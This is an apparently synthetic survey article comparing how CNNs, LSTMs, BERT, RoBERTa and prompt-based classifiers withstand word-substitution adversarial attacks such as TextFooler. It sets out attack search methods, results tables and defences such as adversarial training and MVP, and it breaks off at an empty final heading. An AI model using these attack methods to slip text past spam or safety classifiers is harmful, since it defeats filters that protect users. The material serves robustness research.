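# Do pretraining and model scale protect text classifiers against word-substitution attacks?

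## Word-substitution attacks, the classifiers compared and the measures used

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. A word-substitution attack searches for single-word replacements that are meant to keep the meaning but make the classifier give a wrong label. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, labelled "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence. When "spotless" replaced "perfect", it labelled the sentence negative with 100% confidence. Longer texts tend to need more changes. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), changing five words switched the label of a scathing review from negative (78.0%)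 to positive (59.8%). The changes included "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters".

Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, point to spam filtering and malware detection as areas where models like BERT are widely used and face real opponents. Early word-substitution attacks targeted classifiers that learned mostly from the labelled examples of one task. Later classifiers start from models already trained on very large amounts of text, and the biggest have billions of parameters. Researchers have therefore tested whether this pretraining, or size alone, makes the attacks fail more often, and whether a classifier still needs training on attacked examples.

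### The parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues divide every attack into four parts: a goal, a set of possible changes, constraints on the result and a search method. In classification, the goal is usually to make the classifier predict any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the goal is one particular wrong label, which makes no difference when there are only two labels.

The candidate set is the set of replacements that an attacker may use for a given word. Some attacks take them from a thesaurus. Others use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words and lie close together for words used in similar ways. Ordinary word vectors often put antonyms side by side, since "good" and "bad" appear in the same sentences, so attackers prefer "counter-fitted" vectors, which have been further processed to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. Replacements can also come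 from a masked language model, a network trained to fill gaps in text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) notes that neighbours in the counter-fitted space are likely to be synonyms but may read badly in context, while a masked language model proposes words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, such a model could replace "cat" with "dog" in "I like the cat".

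Attacks use constraints to reject the worst of these. An attack may require the new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, cap the share of words changed, or leave function words such as "the" unchanged. Many attacks also run the original and altered texts through a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector, and reject the altered text if the two vectors are too far apart. These automatic checks stand in for a human reader and may not preserve meaning well.

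The search has to be selective. If a text has $N$ words and each has $M$ candidates, the number of altered texts is

$$(M+1)^N - 1,$$

which for 20 words with 8 candidates each is about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$. Most attacks therefore proceed greedily. They first rank the words by how much the classifier's confidence in the right label depends on each. Then they go down the ranking, try the candidates for one word at a time, keep whichever lowers that confidence most, and stop as soon as the label changes. The cost is at most roughly the number of candidates times the number of words, in queries to the classifier. A greedy search can miss a combination that would have worked, so its failure on a text does not prove the text safe.

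The attacker's access to the classifier matters as much as the search. An attacker who sees only the final label cannot tell whether a failed replacement brought the text closer to an error. Class probabilities show this, and most published attacks rely on them. Researchers call both settings black-box. In the white-box setting, the attacker can also compute gradients, which measure how the classifier's loss responds to small changes in each word's vector. Gradients save time because the attacker can rank all the words after one forward and backward pass, whereas ranking words by deleting each in turn takes one query per word. When Yoo and Qi replaced the deletion ranking in one existing attack with a gradient ranking, the time to attack 1,000 film reviews fell from 17,268 seconds to 8,760.

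*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) attacked SAFER, a defence that classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the results. The test used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted into four topics. After the attack, SAFER classified 31.8% of articles correctly when it averaged the copies' scores and 78.6% when it counted their votes. Nearly all the copies voted the same way, so a single replacement seldom changed the count and gave the attack no information about which replacements to try next. Li and colleagues considered it unfair to compare the second figure with other defences because there was a lack of attacks suited to voting.

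### What each kind of classifier has learned beforehand

Pretraining means training a network on large amounts of unlabelled text before training it on the classification task. The classifiers compared fall into three groups by how much pretraining they have had.

Convolutional networks (CNNs) and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) have had the least pretraining. A CNN scans a text through windows a few words wide, while an LSTM processes the words in order and updates a running summary. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, gave both kinds word vectors that the GloVe method had derived from 6 billion tokens of Wikipedia and newswire text. The rest of each network started from random values and was trained only on the labelled examples, of which there were about 9,000 in the smallest classification task and 560,000 in the largest. So even these models have some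 pretraining, but it covers only which words resemble each other, not how words combine. Each word has the same vector in every sentence.

A pretrained encoder is a BERT-style model, usually with 100 to 400 million parameters, that turns a text into vectors used to predict a label. The version of BERT that Jin and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters and 12 layers, all pretrained to fill in hidden words from the words on both sides. RoBERTa, which appears in many of the same experiments, keeps BERT's design but was pretrained for longer on more text. To make a classifier, practitioners fine-tune the encoder, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. They usually put a small output network with random starting values on top of the vector that represents the whole text, then train the encoder and output network together (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023, *Model-tuning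 Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*).

An LLM classifier is a large generative language model, pretrained to continue text, that assigns labels. Developers can fine-tune it for the task, much as they would an encoder, or prompt it without changing its parameters. The prompt contains an instruction or a few labelled examples, followed by the text to classify, and the label comes from the model's continuation. A prompted model behind a commercial interface may return words without probabilities, which puts the attacker in the label-only position.

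BERT differs from an LSTM in architecture and size as well as pretraining, so a difference in their robustness to attack could be due to any or all of these.

### Clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, attack success rate

Suppose a test set has $n$ texts, the classifier gets $c$ of them right before the attack, and the attack turns $s$ of those $c$ into errors. Then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{c-s}{n},$$

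$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{s}{c} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{clean accuracy}}.$$

Texts that the classifier gets wrong before any attack count as errors in the accuracy under attack but are excluded from the attack success rate. Alzantot and colleagues attacked only correctly classified texts so that differences in clean accuracy would not confound the result.

The two measures of robustness can put models in opposite orders. Let model A fall from 80% to 20% and model B from 95% to 22%. B classifies more of the attacked texts correctly. Yet the success rate against A is $1 - 20/80 = 75\%$ and against B it is $1 - 22/95 = 76.8\%$, so by that measure A is the sturdier. Something like this happened in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, on AG News with BERT as the underlying model. Training on added attacked examples left 38.6% accuracy under attack and a success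 rate of 58.9%; RanMASK, a defence that pools predictions over randomly masked copies of a text, left 37.9% and 58.7%. The first defence wins on accuracy and the second on success rate, because RanMASK had the lower clean accuracy (91.7% against 94.4%). Neither margin means much in a sample of 1,000 texts, where the standard error of such a figure is about 1.5 percentage points. (Published figures can also miss the identity above by a few tenths. Li and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set and the other two quantities on the sample.)

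The choice of measure affects comparisons between kinds of classifier. Pretrained encoders usually have higher clean accuracy. On a set of short film reviews, Jin and colleagues reported 79.9% for the CNN and 85.8% for BERT. Accuracy under attack includes this initial advantage, while the success rate removes it. Someone who wants to know how many texts a deployed classifier will still get right needs the first measure. The second more closely reflects how easily an attack can change a correct decision.

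### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

An undefended model has trained on ordinary examples only. Adversarial training adds inputs, or input vectors, altered during training to raise the model's loss, the number that measures how wrong its output is. For the altered inputs alone, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' \in B(x)} L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big)\right],$$

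where $x$ is a text with label $y$, $f_\theta$ the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $B(x)$ the set of permitted alterations of $x$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, finding the permitted alteration that hurts most. The outer minimum adjusts the parameters so that even this alteration does little damage. In practice the loss also includes a term for the unaltered text, as in the version that Dong and colleagues use for fine-tuning, since a classifier has to go on handling ordinary input.

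One way to approximate the inner maximum is to run a word-substitution attack on the training texts. Yoo and Qi do this and minimise the sum of the losses on the original and attacked versions, weighted equally. Attacking at every training step would be too slow, so they generate attacked texts once before each pass through the data, by default for 20% of it. The model then trains on real word sequences. However, the choice of candidate set can make the defence look stronger than it is. DNE, which trains on mixtures of a word's vector and those of its synonyms, reached 28.7% accuracy under attack on AG News when Li and colleagues trained it without the attacker's synonym list, and 44.9% when they trained it with the list.

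The alternative is to alter the word vectors. Words are discrete, so "good" can't be moved slightly in the direction of greater loss, as Raman and colleagues explain, but its vector can move by any amount. If $X$ is the sequence of vectors for a text, training uses a perturbation $\delta$, with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, chosen to raise the loss at $X + \delta$. Finding $\delta$ takes only a few gradient steps and requires no synonym list or sentence encoder. However, $X + \delta$ generally doesn't correspond to any sentence, so only experiments can establish whether resistance to such points carries over to actual synonyms.

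Certified training minimises a provable upper bound on the loss over every allowed substitution. The guarantee covers only the substitutions in the chosen candidate set, so it does not extend to an attacker who uses other substitutions.

### Five attacks that recur

The Genetic attack, from Alzantot and colleagues, keeps a population of altered texts, recombines the most damaging ones and mutates them over several generations. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, which takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet and orders the swaps by combining each word's importance with the loss of confidence that its best synonym causes. TextFooler, from Jin and colleagues, searches greedily over each word's neighbours in counter-fitted embeddings. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also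 uses a greedy search but takes its candidates from BERT's masked language model. A2T, from Yoo and Qi, ranks words by gradient and uses a lighter sentence encoder, which makes it fast enough to run during training.

Their settings differ widely. Those for PWWS and BERT-Attack below are the ones in the TextAttack software, the others come from the original papers.

| Attack | Candidates for each word | Main limits on the altered text |
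|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 8 nearest counter-fitted neighbours, cut to 4 by a language model | at most 20% of words changed (film reviews) |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | no similarity threshold, no cap on words changed |
| TextFooler | up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours, word similarity above 0.7 | same part of speech; sentence similarity above a threshold |
| BERT-Attack | 48 proposals from a masked language model | at most 40% of words changed; sentence similarity at least 0.2 |
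| A2T | 20 counter-fitted neighbours, word similarity at least 0.8 | same part of speech; at most 10% of words changed; sentence similarity at least 0.9 |

Even the sentence thresholds are not on one scale, since A2T computes similarity with a different encoder from BERT-Attack's.

Figures from different papers are therefore not comparable, even for attacks with the same name. On IMDB film reviews, Alzantot and colleagues reported a 97% success rate for the Genetic attack against an LSTM. Morris and colleagues reported 73.0% for a faster version with a stricter language-model filter, against their own LSTM. The ranking of attacks can also change. In the BERT-Attack paper, Li and colleagues reported that BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 10.6% under their attack and 12.5% under TextFooler, so theirs was stronger. The 2021 benchmark tested both attacks under the same limits: 50 candidates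 per word, at most 30% of words changed, sentence similarity of at least 0.84 and a cap on queries. BERT's accuracy was then 27.2% under BERT-Attack and 19.1% under TextFooler.

Models can be compared only within one experiment, where they face the same attack under the same limits, and the result applies only to that attack. Yoo and Qi tested undefended BERT and RoBERTa on IMDB. RoBERTa looked more robust against A2T, which succeeded on 34.3% of texts against RoBERTa and 42.9% against BERT. It looked less robust against TextFooler, which succeeded on 95.2% against RoBERTa and 85.0% against BERT.

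## The 2019 TextFooler test of CNNs, LSTMs and BERT

When Jin and colleagues published TextFooler in 2019, BERT was new and almost nobody had attacked it as a text classifier. They ran the same attack on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using the same data, so their paper is a natural starting point for asking whether pretraining helps. Researchers still use the attack. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) reports that TextFooler cut the accuracy of an undefended BERT on IMDB film reviews from 92.1% to 10.3%, close to what Jin and colleagues had found.

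### How TextFooler chooses words and replacements

TextFooler needs class probabilities but no access to the classifier's parameters. It starts by deleting each word in turn and recording what happens to the prediction. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability the classifier gives to the right label $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w_i}$ be the text without its $i$-th word. The importance of that word is

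$$I_{w_i} = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i}) & \text{if the label stays } Y,\\[4pt] \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w_i}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if the label changes to } \bar Y. \end{cases}$$

Suppose a classifier assigns a review a 0.95 probability of being positive. If deleting "film" lowers that to 0.93, "film" scores 0.02. If deleting "riveting" lowers it to 0.30, the label flips, and "riveting" scores $(0.95-0.30)+(0.70-0.05)=1.30$. The second term, the rise in the probability of the negative label, pushes words whose deletion flips the label to the top of the ranking. TextFooler then drops stop words such as "the" and "when" from the list.

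Much of the attack's effect comes from this ranking. Jin and colleagues also tested a version that picked words at random instead, while changing the same share of each text. BERT then kept 68.3% accuracy on short film reviews, compared with 11.5% under the ranked attack, and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 12.5%.

For the top-ranked word, the attack collects up to 50 counter-fitted neighbours. Jin and colleagues chose a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7 by experiment, but their released code seems to have used a looser one. A comment in the TextAttack source code gives the working threshold as 0.5, based on the original code and some test runs. The attack then filters the candidates by part of speech, though TextAttack's version still lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

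TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network from Google, to compare the result with the text just before the swap. It rejects candidates whose similarity falls below a preset threshold $\epsilon$, but the paper doesn't give the threshold's value. TextAttack's version allows an angle of up to about 0.5 radians (29 degrees) between the two sentence vectors, measured over a window of 15 words, and skips the check for shorter texts. Because each comparison uses the already altered text instead of the original, small shifts in meaning can add up over several swaps.

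If several of the candidates that passed change the label, TextFooler then picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, it makes the usual greedy choice among them. In one successful attack on the LSTM, it flipped the label of a one-sentence review by changing "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully".

Removing the sentence check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack only moderately, from 11.5% to 6.2% on short film reviews and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB.

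### Five classification tasks

Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts from each of five datasets: AG News, MR (single sentences from film reviews), IMDB (whole film reviews), Yelp (business reviews) and Fake (news articles labelled genuine or fake). All but AG News have two labels. The CNN had 100 filters for each of three window sizes, and the LSTM had one bidirectional layer of 150 units.

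The success rates below follow from the two accuracies. The other figures are the ones Jin and colleagues reported.

| Dataset (average words) | Model | Clean accuracy, % | Accuracy under attack, % | Attack success rate, % | Words changed, % | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | CNN | 78.0 | 2.8 | 96.4 | 14.3 | 123 |
| | LSTM | 80.7 | 3.1 | 96.2 | 14.9 | 126 |
| | BERT | 86.0 | 11.5 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 166 |
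| IMDB (215) | CNN | 89.2 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 3.5 | 524 |
| | LSTM | 89.8 | 0.3 | 99.7 | 5.1 | 666 |
| | BERT | 90.9 | 13.6 | 85.0 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (152) | CNN | 93.8 | 1.1 | 98.8 | 8.3 | 487 |
| | LSTM | 96.0 | 2.1 | 97.8 | 10.6 | 629 |
| | BERT | 97.0 | 6.6 | 93.2 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG News (43) | CNN | 91.5 | 1.5 | 98.4 | 15.2 | 228 |
| | LSTM | 91.3 | 3.8 | 95.8 | 18.6 | 273 |
| | BERT | 94.2 | 12.5 | 86.7 | 22.0 | 357 |
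| Fake (885) | CNN | 96.7 | 15.9 | 83.6 | 11.0 | 3,367 |
| | LSTM | 94.0 | 16.4 | 82.6 | 10.1 | 3,343 |
| | BERT | 97.8 | 19.3 | 80.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

The attack has its lowest success rate against BERT on all five datasets, so BERT's advantage does not come only from starting with more correct answers. The difference is clearest on IMDB, where the attack failed on 3 of the 898 reviews that the LSTM had classified correctly and on 136 of the 909 that BERT had. On fake news the gap is only 2 to 3 points, so sampling could account for much of it. All three models kept more accuracy there because the attack easily made genuine articles look fake to them but rarely made fake articles look genuine.

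BERT also took more queries to attack. On IMDB, the attack used an average of 1,134 queries per review against BERT, 666 against the LSTM and 524 against the CNN. Roughly 215 of these go to ranking the words, whatever the model, so the search for replacements took about three times as many queries against BERT as against the CNN, and twice as many as against the LSTM. Failed attacks may account for some of the difference, since an attack fails only after trying every word on its list.

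Still, the attack changes the label of nearly every text for one model and five in six for the other, so a spammer who can make a thousand queries per message would get past either model most of the time. These rates also count every changed label as a success, even if the text's meaning changed too. Human judges in Jin and colleagues' study thought the meaning mostly survived, but *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the word-substitution attacks it analysed did not preserve it.

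Jin and colleagues also tested each model on altered IMDB reviews that had fooled another. BERT correctly classified 90.2% of the reviews that had fooled the CNN and 87.9% of those that had fooled the LSTM. Its accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews is about 92%, so changes made to fool another model lowered it only slightly. Likewise, the CNN correctly classified 84.1% of the reviews that had fooled BERT, and the LSTM 85.1%. An attacker who can't query BERT and has to prepare texts against a smaller model would therefore do much worse than the attacks in the table.

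### Textual entailment

The same paper compared BERT with two LSTM-based models, InferSent and ESIM, on textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The SNLI dataset uses sentences derived from image captions, while the MultiNLI dataset draws on several genres, including fiction and government reports. The MultiNLI figures here are for the "matched" test sentences, which come from the same genres as the training data.

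| Model | SNLI clean, % | SNLI under attack, % | SNLI success rate, % | MultiNLI clean, % | MultiNLI under attack, % | MultiNLI success rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.3 | 3.5 | 95.8 | 70.9 | 6.7 | 90.6 |
| ESIM | 86.5 | 5.1 | 94.1 | 77.6 | 7.7 | 90.1 |
| BERT | 89.4 | 4.0 | 95.5 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 88.7 |

BERT's advantage nearly disappeared under attack. It had the highest clean accuracy on both datasets, but ESIM was slightly more accurate on the attacked SNLI examples, and the query counts hardly differed (57, 58 and 60 on SNLI).

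The task may explain part of this. The sentences average 8 to 11 words, and a single word can decide the answer. Jin and colleagues give the example of a premise about a kid running. "A kid is running" follows from it, but "a girl is running" does not, so a model that changes its answer after that swap has made no mistake. A model that is more sensitive to word meaning could even score worse on this measure. Removing the sentence check lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on SNLI only from 4.0% to 3.6%, so the check offers little protection in such short texts.

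### LSTMs and BERT under other attacks

Results from one attack and one set of trained models might have favoured BERT by chance. In their TextAttack paper, Morris and colleagues re-ran several attacks on their own LSTM and BERT classifiers. Jin was a co-author, so the check is not fully independent, but the models were new. The BAE attack takes its candidate replacement words from BERT's masked language model. PSO, from *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), takes them from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into basic units. It searches with a "swarm" of altered texts that move towards the best ones found so far. SST-2 is another set of film-review sentences. Each cell gives the success rate against the LSTM, then against BERT.

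| Attack | MR | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic (faster version) | 64.6 / 40.7 | 70.8 / 46.5 | 73.0 / 46.7 | 27.7 / 18.1 |
| BAE | 74.4 / 61.5 | 72.7 / 66.6 | 88.8 / 55.6 | 21.4 / 16.9 |
| PSO | 94.9 / 92.7 | 96.5 / 91.3 | 100 / 100 | 83.7 / 79.4 |
| TextFooler | 97.4 / 88.7 | 98.8 / 94.8 | 100 / 100 | 95.3 / 79.5 |

BERT had the lower rate in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied in the other two. The size of the gap depends heavily on the attack. On film reviews, it was 24 to 26 points under the Genetic attack, which has a strict language-model filter, but 5 points or less under the more permissive PSO, which succeeds on nearly every text and so can't separate the models well.

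Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler had an 85.0% success rate against BERT on IMDB, while Morris and colleagues reported 100%. Morris and colleagues used only 100 IMDB reviews because some of the attacks took days, but an attack with a true success rate of 85% would almost never succeed on every text in a sample of even 90. Something in the model or the implementation must have differed. Even in Morris and colleagues' test, TextFooler changed 7.2% of the words to defeat BERT, compared with 2.4% to defeat the LSTM.

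An attack's success rate can depend heavily on how a particular model was trained. In a University of Virginia poster, *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?*, Chen, Ji and Evans ran the Genetic attack on LSTM and BERT sentiment classifiers and counted a success only when the model gave the wrong label at least 70% confidence. In their first version, which used the same data to validate and attack the models, the attack succeeded on 93.5% of texts against the LSTM and 45.5% against BERT. In the second, which used separate data, the rates were 36.75% and 27.0%. The attack succeeded less often against BERT both times, but the LSTM's rate fell by 57 points between versions, more than the gap between the models in either. Chen and colleagues suggest that the second pair of models was less confident in general, which would make the 70% threshold harder to reach.

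A greedy search could also be worse at finding BERT's errors than an LSTM's, and the difference in success rates would then overstate the difference in robustness. Two papers provide some evidence for this. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) kept TextFooler's constraints but replaced its greedy search with a genetic one. The success rate against BERT on MR rose from 91.1% to 95.0%, with about 40 times as many queries. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) compared a greedy search with a local search, which keeps revising its earlier choices, using HowNet candidates on IMDB. Local search raised the success rate against BERT from 91.2% to 94.2%, but there was almost no room for improvement against the LSTM, where greedy search already reached 99.8%. Greedy search again needed nearly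 twice as many queries for BERT as for the LSTM (3,967 against 2,103).

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, went further and removed the search altogether for small numbers of changes. They allowed five candidates per word, the same for every attack, and tested all the combinations of up to $r$ changed words. A text of $n$ words in which each position has at most $v$ options, including the original word, has no more than

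$$\binom{n}{r}\, v^{\,r}$$

such versions. For 20 words, six options and three changes that is 246,240, few enough to try them all. If none of them changes the label, the text is provably safe against that candidate set up to $r$ changes, however clever the attacker.

Yang and colleagues also ran three searches that could change at most 25% of the words: TextFooler's, PSO and their own PDP. PDP keeps several promising altered texts at each step, while a greedy search keeps only one. Each cell gives the LSTM's figure, then BERT's. Lower figures are better for the model in the first three columns and worse in the last.

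| Dataset | TextFooler success, % | PSO success, % | PDP success, % | Texts safe against any 3 changes, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 55.0 / 33.8 | 72.3 / 60.7 | 74.4 / 65.0 | 28.0 / 43.5 |
| IMDB | 85.4 / 71.4 | 94.7 / 87.1 | 98.9 / 89.9 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| SNLI | 59.2 / 63.6 | 50.5 / 58.7 | 76.4 / 84.5 | 17.5 / 7.6 |

On MR, BERT is also harder to fool in the exhaustive test, so a weak search can't be the whole explanation. BERT also did better on IMDB, but the 7-point gap could be due to chance because only 200 texts were sampled. On SNLI, BERT is easier to fool under every attack and in the exhaustive test. The 2021 comparison of search methods found a small difference in the same direction, with greedy search succeeding 74.5% of the time against the LSTM and 75.8% against BERT. I therefore wouldn't assume that BERT's advantage on sentiment and news topics extends to entailment.

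Yang and colleagues also generated 5,000 random altered versions of each text, again with up to a quarter of the words changed, and measured how many each model classified correctly. BERT classified more than 90% of the versions correctly for 91.0% of MR texts, compared with 79.2% for the LSTM. They report that BERT did better by this measure on all three datasets, including SNLI. Combinations of substitutions that cause errors are therefore rarer for BERT, even where an attacker finds one more often.

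### A first attempt at adversarial training

Jin and colleagues also did a small test of whether training on attacked examples helps. They ran TextFooler on the MR and SNLI training sets, added the texts that fooled BERT to the original data with their correct labels, retrained BERT and attacked the new model. Accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7% on MR and from 4.0% to 8.3% on SNLI, but the retrained model still lost most of its accuracy. The attack also had to change more words, 21.0% instead of 16.7% on MR.

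Morris and colleagues did not reproduce this modest gain in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. They added 7,382 TextFooler examples to the MR training set, fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds and found no significant change in robustness. Results varied considerably between seeds and between training epochs. Morris and colleagues suspect that Jin and colleagues trained one model on each version of the data and saw an improvement by chance. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from training on examples from their Genetic attack.

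Both experiments used a weak form of the min-max training described earlier. The altered texts came from attacks on the old, undefended model and stayed the same while the new model trained. A model can learn to handle a fixed set of altered texts and still misclassify those from a fresh attack, so the failure here is only weak evidence about training that regenerates its examples.

### Differences between BERT and the smaller models

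None of these comparisons separates the effect of BERT's pretraining from the effects of its architecture and size. Excluding word vectors, the CNN in Jin and colleagues' experiment has about 0.24 million filter weights and the LSTM has roughly 0.4 million weights, while BERT has 110 million parameters in total.

Jin and colleagues observed that models with higher clean accuracy tend to be harder to attack, but accuracy does not explain BERT's greater robustness on Yelp. The LSTM was slightly more accurate than BERT on the full Yelp test set (96.6% against 96.1%), yet TextFooler succeeded against the LSTM more often.

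The smaller models' pretrained GloVe vectors may also affect the results. The LSTMs in the original BAE study used counter-fitted GloVe vectors, which place synonyms close together, and the attack succeeded on 73.2% of IMDB reviews. It succeeded on 88.8% against Morris and colleagues' LSTM, which used ordinary GloVe vectors. They had expected a higher rate because of the different vectors, but their rate against BERT was also about 10 points above the original study's, so the vectors probably explain only part of the difference. Measuring what BERT's pretraining adds would require attacking a network of the same design and size trained only on the labelled texts.

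## Experiments that isolate what pretraining contributes

A few experiments isolate the effect of pretraining, either by removing it from a network or by changing how much of it remains after fine-tuning. Some of them were designed to answer a different question.

### Networks that start from random values

Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, attacked three sentiment classifiers for Yelp reviews: an LSTM with an attention layer, an ordinary fine-tuned BERT, and a BERT-style network trained from random weights on only the labelled reviews. Because the labelled data was limited, they gave the last network three layers instead of BERT's 12. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 90.7% for the LSTM and 93.7% for BERT.

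Each attack could change only one word. Hsieh and colleagues used 100 reviews that all three models had classified correctly, so the success rates below are also counts of reviews.

| Attack | LSTM, % | BERT-style, no pretraining, % | BERT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms from a fixed list | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Any word in place of the one with most attention | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Any word in place of the most important one | 79 | 53 | 52 |
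| The same, choosing the word that moves the sentence vector least | 78 | 53 | 50 |

Only the first attack draws on synonyms. The last attack is also meant to preserve meaning, but it turned "my visit" into "cello visit" and "absolutely great!" into "absolutely great soluble!". Human raters gave the original label to 68.8% of the texts it altered to attack BERT and 52.1% of those it altered to attack the LSTM. The second figure is close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

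Under the synonym attack, the success rate falls from 27% to 15% when the attention-based network replaces the LSTM, and from 15% to 6% when pretraining and nine more layers are added. With 100 reviews, each of these gaps is only about two standard errors. When the attacker can insert any word in the most important position, pretraining makes almost no difference. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that attention-based models are more robust than recurrent ones with or without pretraining, which fits their figures. However, their design can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of depth. They left the unpretrained network out of their entailment test because its accuracy was too low.

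Raman and colleagues ran a cleaner control by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base from randomly initialized weights, with the architecture and size unchanged. They did this to explain a result about prompts, but it also provides the comparison missing from the tests of LSTMs against BERT. On AG News, removing the pretraining lowered clean accuracy by only 5 points, from 94.5% to 89.5%. Accuracy under TextFooler fell from 42.9% to 13.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.6% to 85.0%. Under TextBugger, a similar attack with fewer candidates per word, accuracy was 61.8% with pretraining and 19.4% without.

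They repeated the comparison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and the success rate rose from 65.0% to 77.9%. However, the unpretrained network reached only 67.0% clean accuracy on a two-way choice, so it had learned little of the task and its robustness is hard to interpret.

The AG News result is fairly strong evidence that pretraining itself protects a classifier, although it covers only one dataset and one kind of network. It measures the full effect of pretraining, including the effect of learning which words are similar. The LSTMs and CNNs in earlier tests already got that information from their GloVe vectors, so the 30-point difference in success rate overstates the effect of the pretraining they lacked.

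### Filling a blank instead of adding an output layer

The main experiment by Raman and colleagues keeps the pretraining and changes how the classifier produces a label. In ordinary fine-tuning, RoBERTa represents the text as the 768 numbers it computes for a special marker at the start of the input. A randomly initialised output network then turns these numbers into a label. It has one layer of 768 × 768 weights, about 590,000, and a smaller layer with 768 weights per label.

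Model-tuning via prompts (MVP) classifies text with the word-predicting layer that RoBERTa already has from pretraining, rather than adding a new output network. It attaches a short template with a blank to the text, such as "The statement is ___". For sentiment, the classifier compares the scores of "positive" and "negative" for the blank. Training then updates all the parameters on the full set of labelled examples, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

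MVP can use several templates and several answer words per label. Let $T$ be the set of templates, $A_y$ the answer words for label $y$, and $z_a(x_t)$ the score of word $a$ for the blank when template $t$ accompanies text $x$. The score of a label is

$$s_y(x) = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\; \max_{a \in A_y} z_a(x_t),$$

and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Within each template it takes the best answer word for each label, then it averages over the templates. Suppose one template gives "positive" 4.0 and "negative" 2.0, while a second gives 1.0 and 2.5. The averages are 2.5 and 2.25, so the label is positive, even though the second template alone would have made it negative. An attacker therefore has to shift the average, which may be harder than fooling one template.

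In the main tests, Raman and colleagues used four templates and one answer word per label, usually the label's name. They also combined both methods with a low-compute form of adversarial training that alters the word vectors in a single step. TextFooler could change at most 10% of the words, or 30% on AG News, and had to keep sentence similarity above 0.84. Partly because of these limits, even undefended models kept far more accuracy than in the 2019 tests. DBPedia is a 14-way topic task, and MRPC asks whether two sentences are paraphrases. The figures are RoBERTa-base's accuracy under attack, averaged over three training runs.

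| Dataset | Fine-tuning, % | Fine-tuning + adversarial training, % | MVP, % | MVP + adversarial training, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 40.2 | 44.0 | 46.9 | 53.8 |
| AG News | 42.9 | 47.7 | 51.5 | 62.7 |
| BoolQ | 28.2 | 39.0 | 42.9 | 52.2 |
| DBPedia | 43.8 | 56.1 | 57.2 | 82.7 |
| MRPC | 41.5 | 42.1 | 44.8 | 46.6 |

MVP without any adversarial training beats ordinary fine-tuning with it on all five datasets, by 1 to 4 points. Clean accuracy barely differs between methods except on BoolQ, where it ranges from 78.9% to 82.0%, so MVP's advantage comes almost entirely from resisting the attack. On BoolQ, the success rate falls from 65.0% under ordinary fine-tuning to 47.7% under MVP. (In a small study by Raman and colleagues, human readers also answered less accurately on altered passages.)

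The pattern is similar for BERT-base. GPT-2, an older generative model, is a partial exception. On AG News, MVP raised its accuracy under TextFooler only from 27.6% to 31.4%, while adversarial training of the ordinary classifier raised it to 39.6%.

Raman and colleagues also trained both kinds of classifier on fractions of the training data. When the two had the same clean accuracy, the MVP model was still more robust. On AG News, it needed about 5% of the examples to match the robustness that ordinary fine-tuning reached with all of them.

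### Why MVP is more robust

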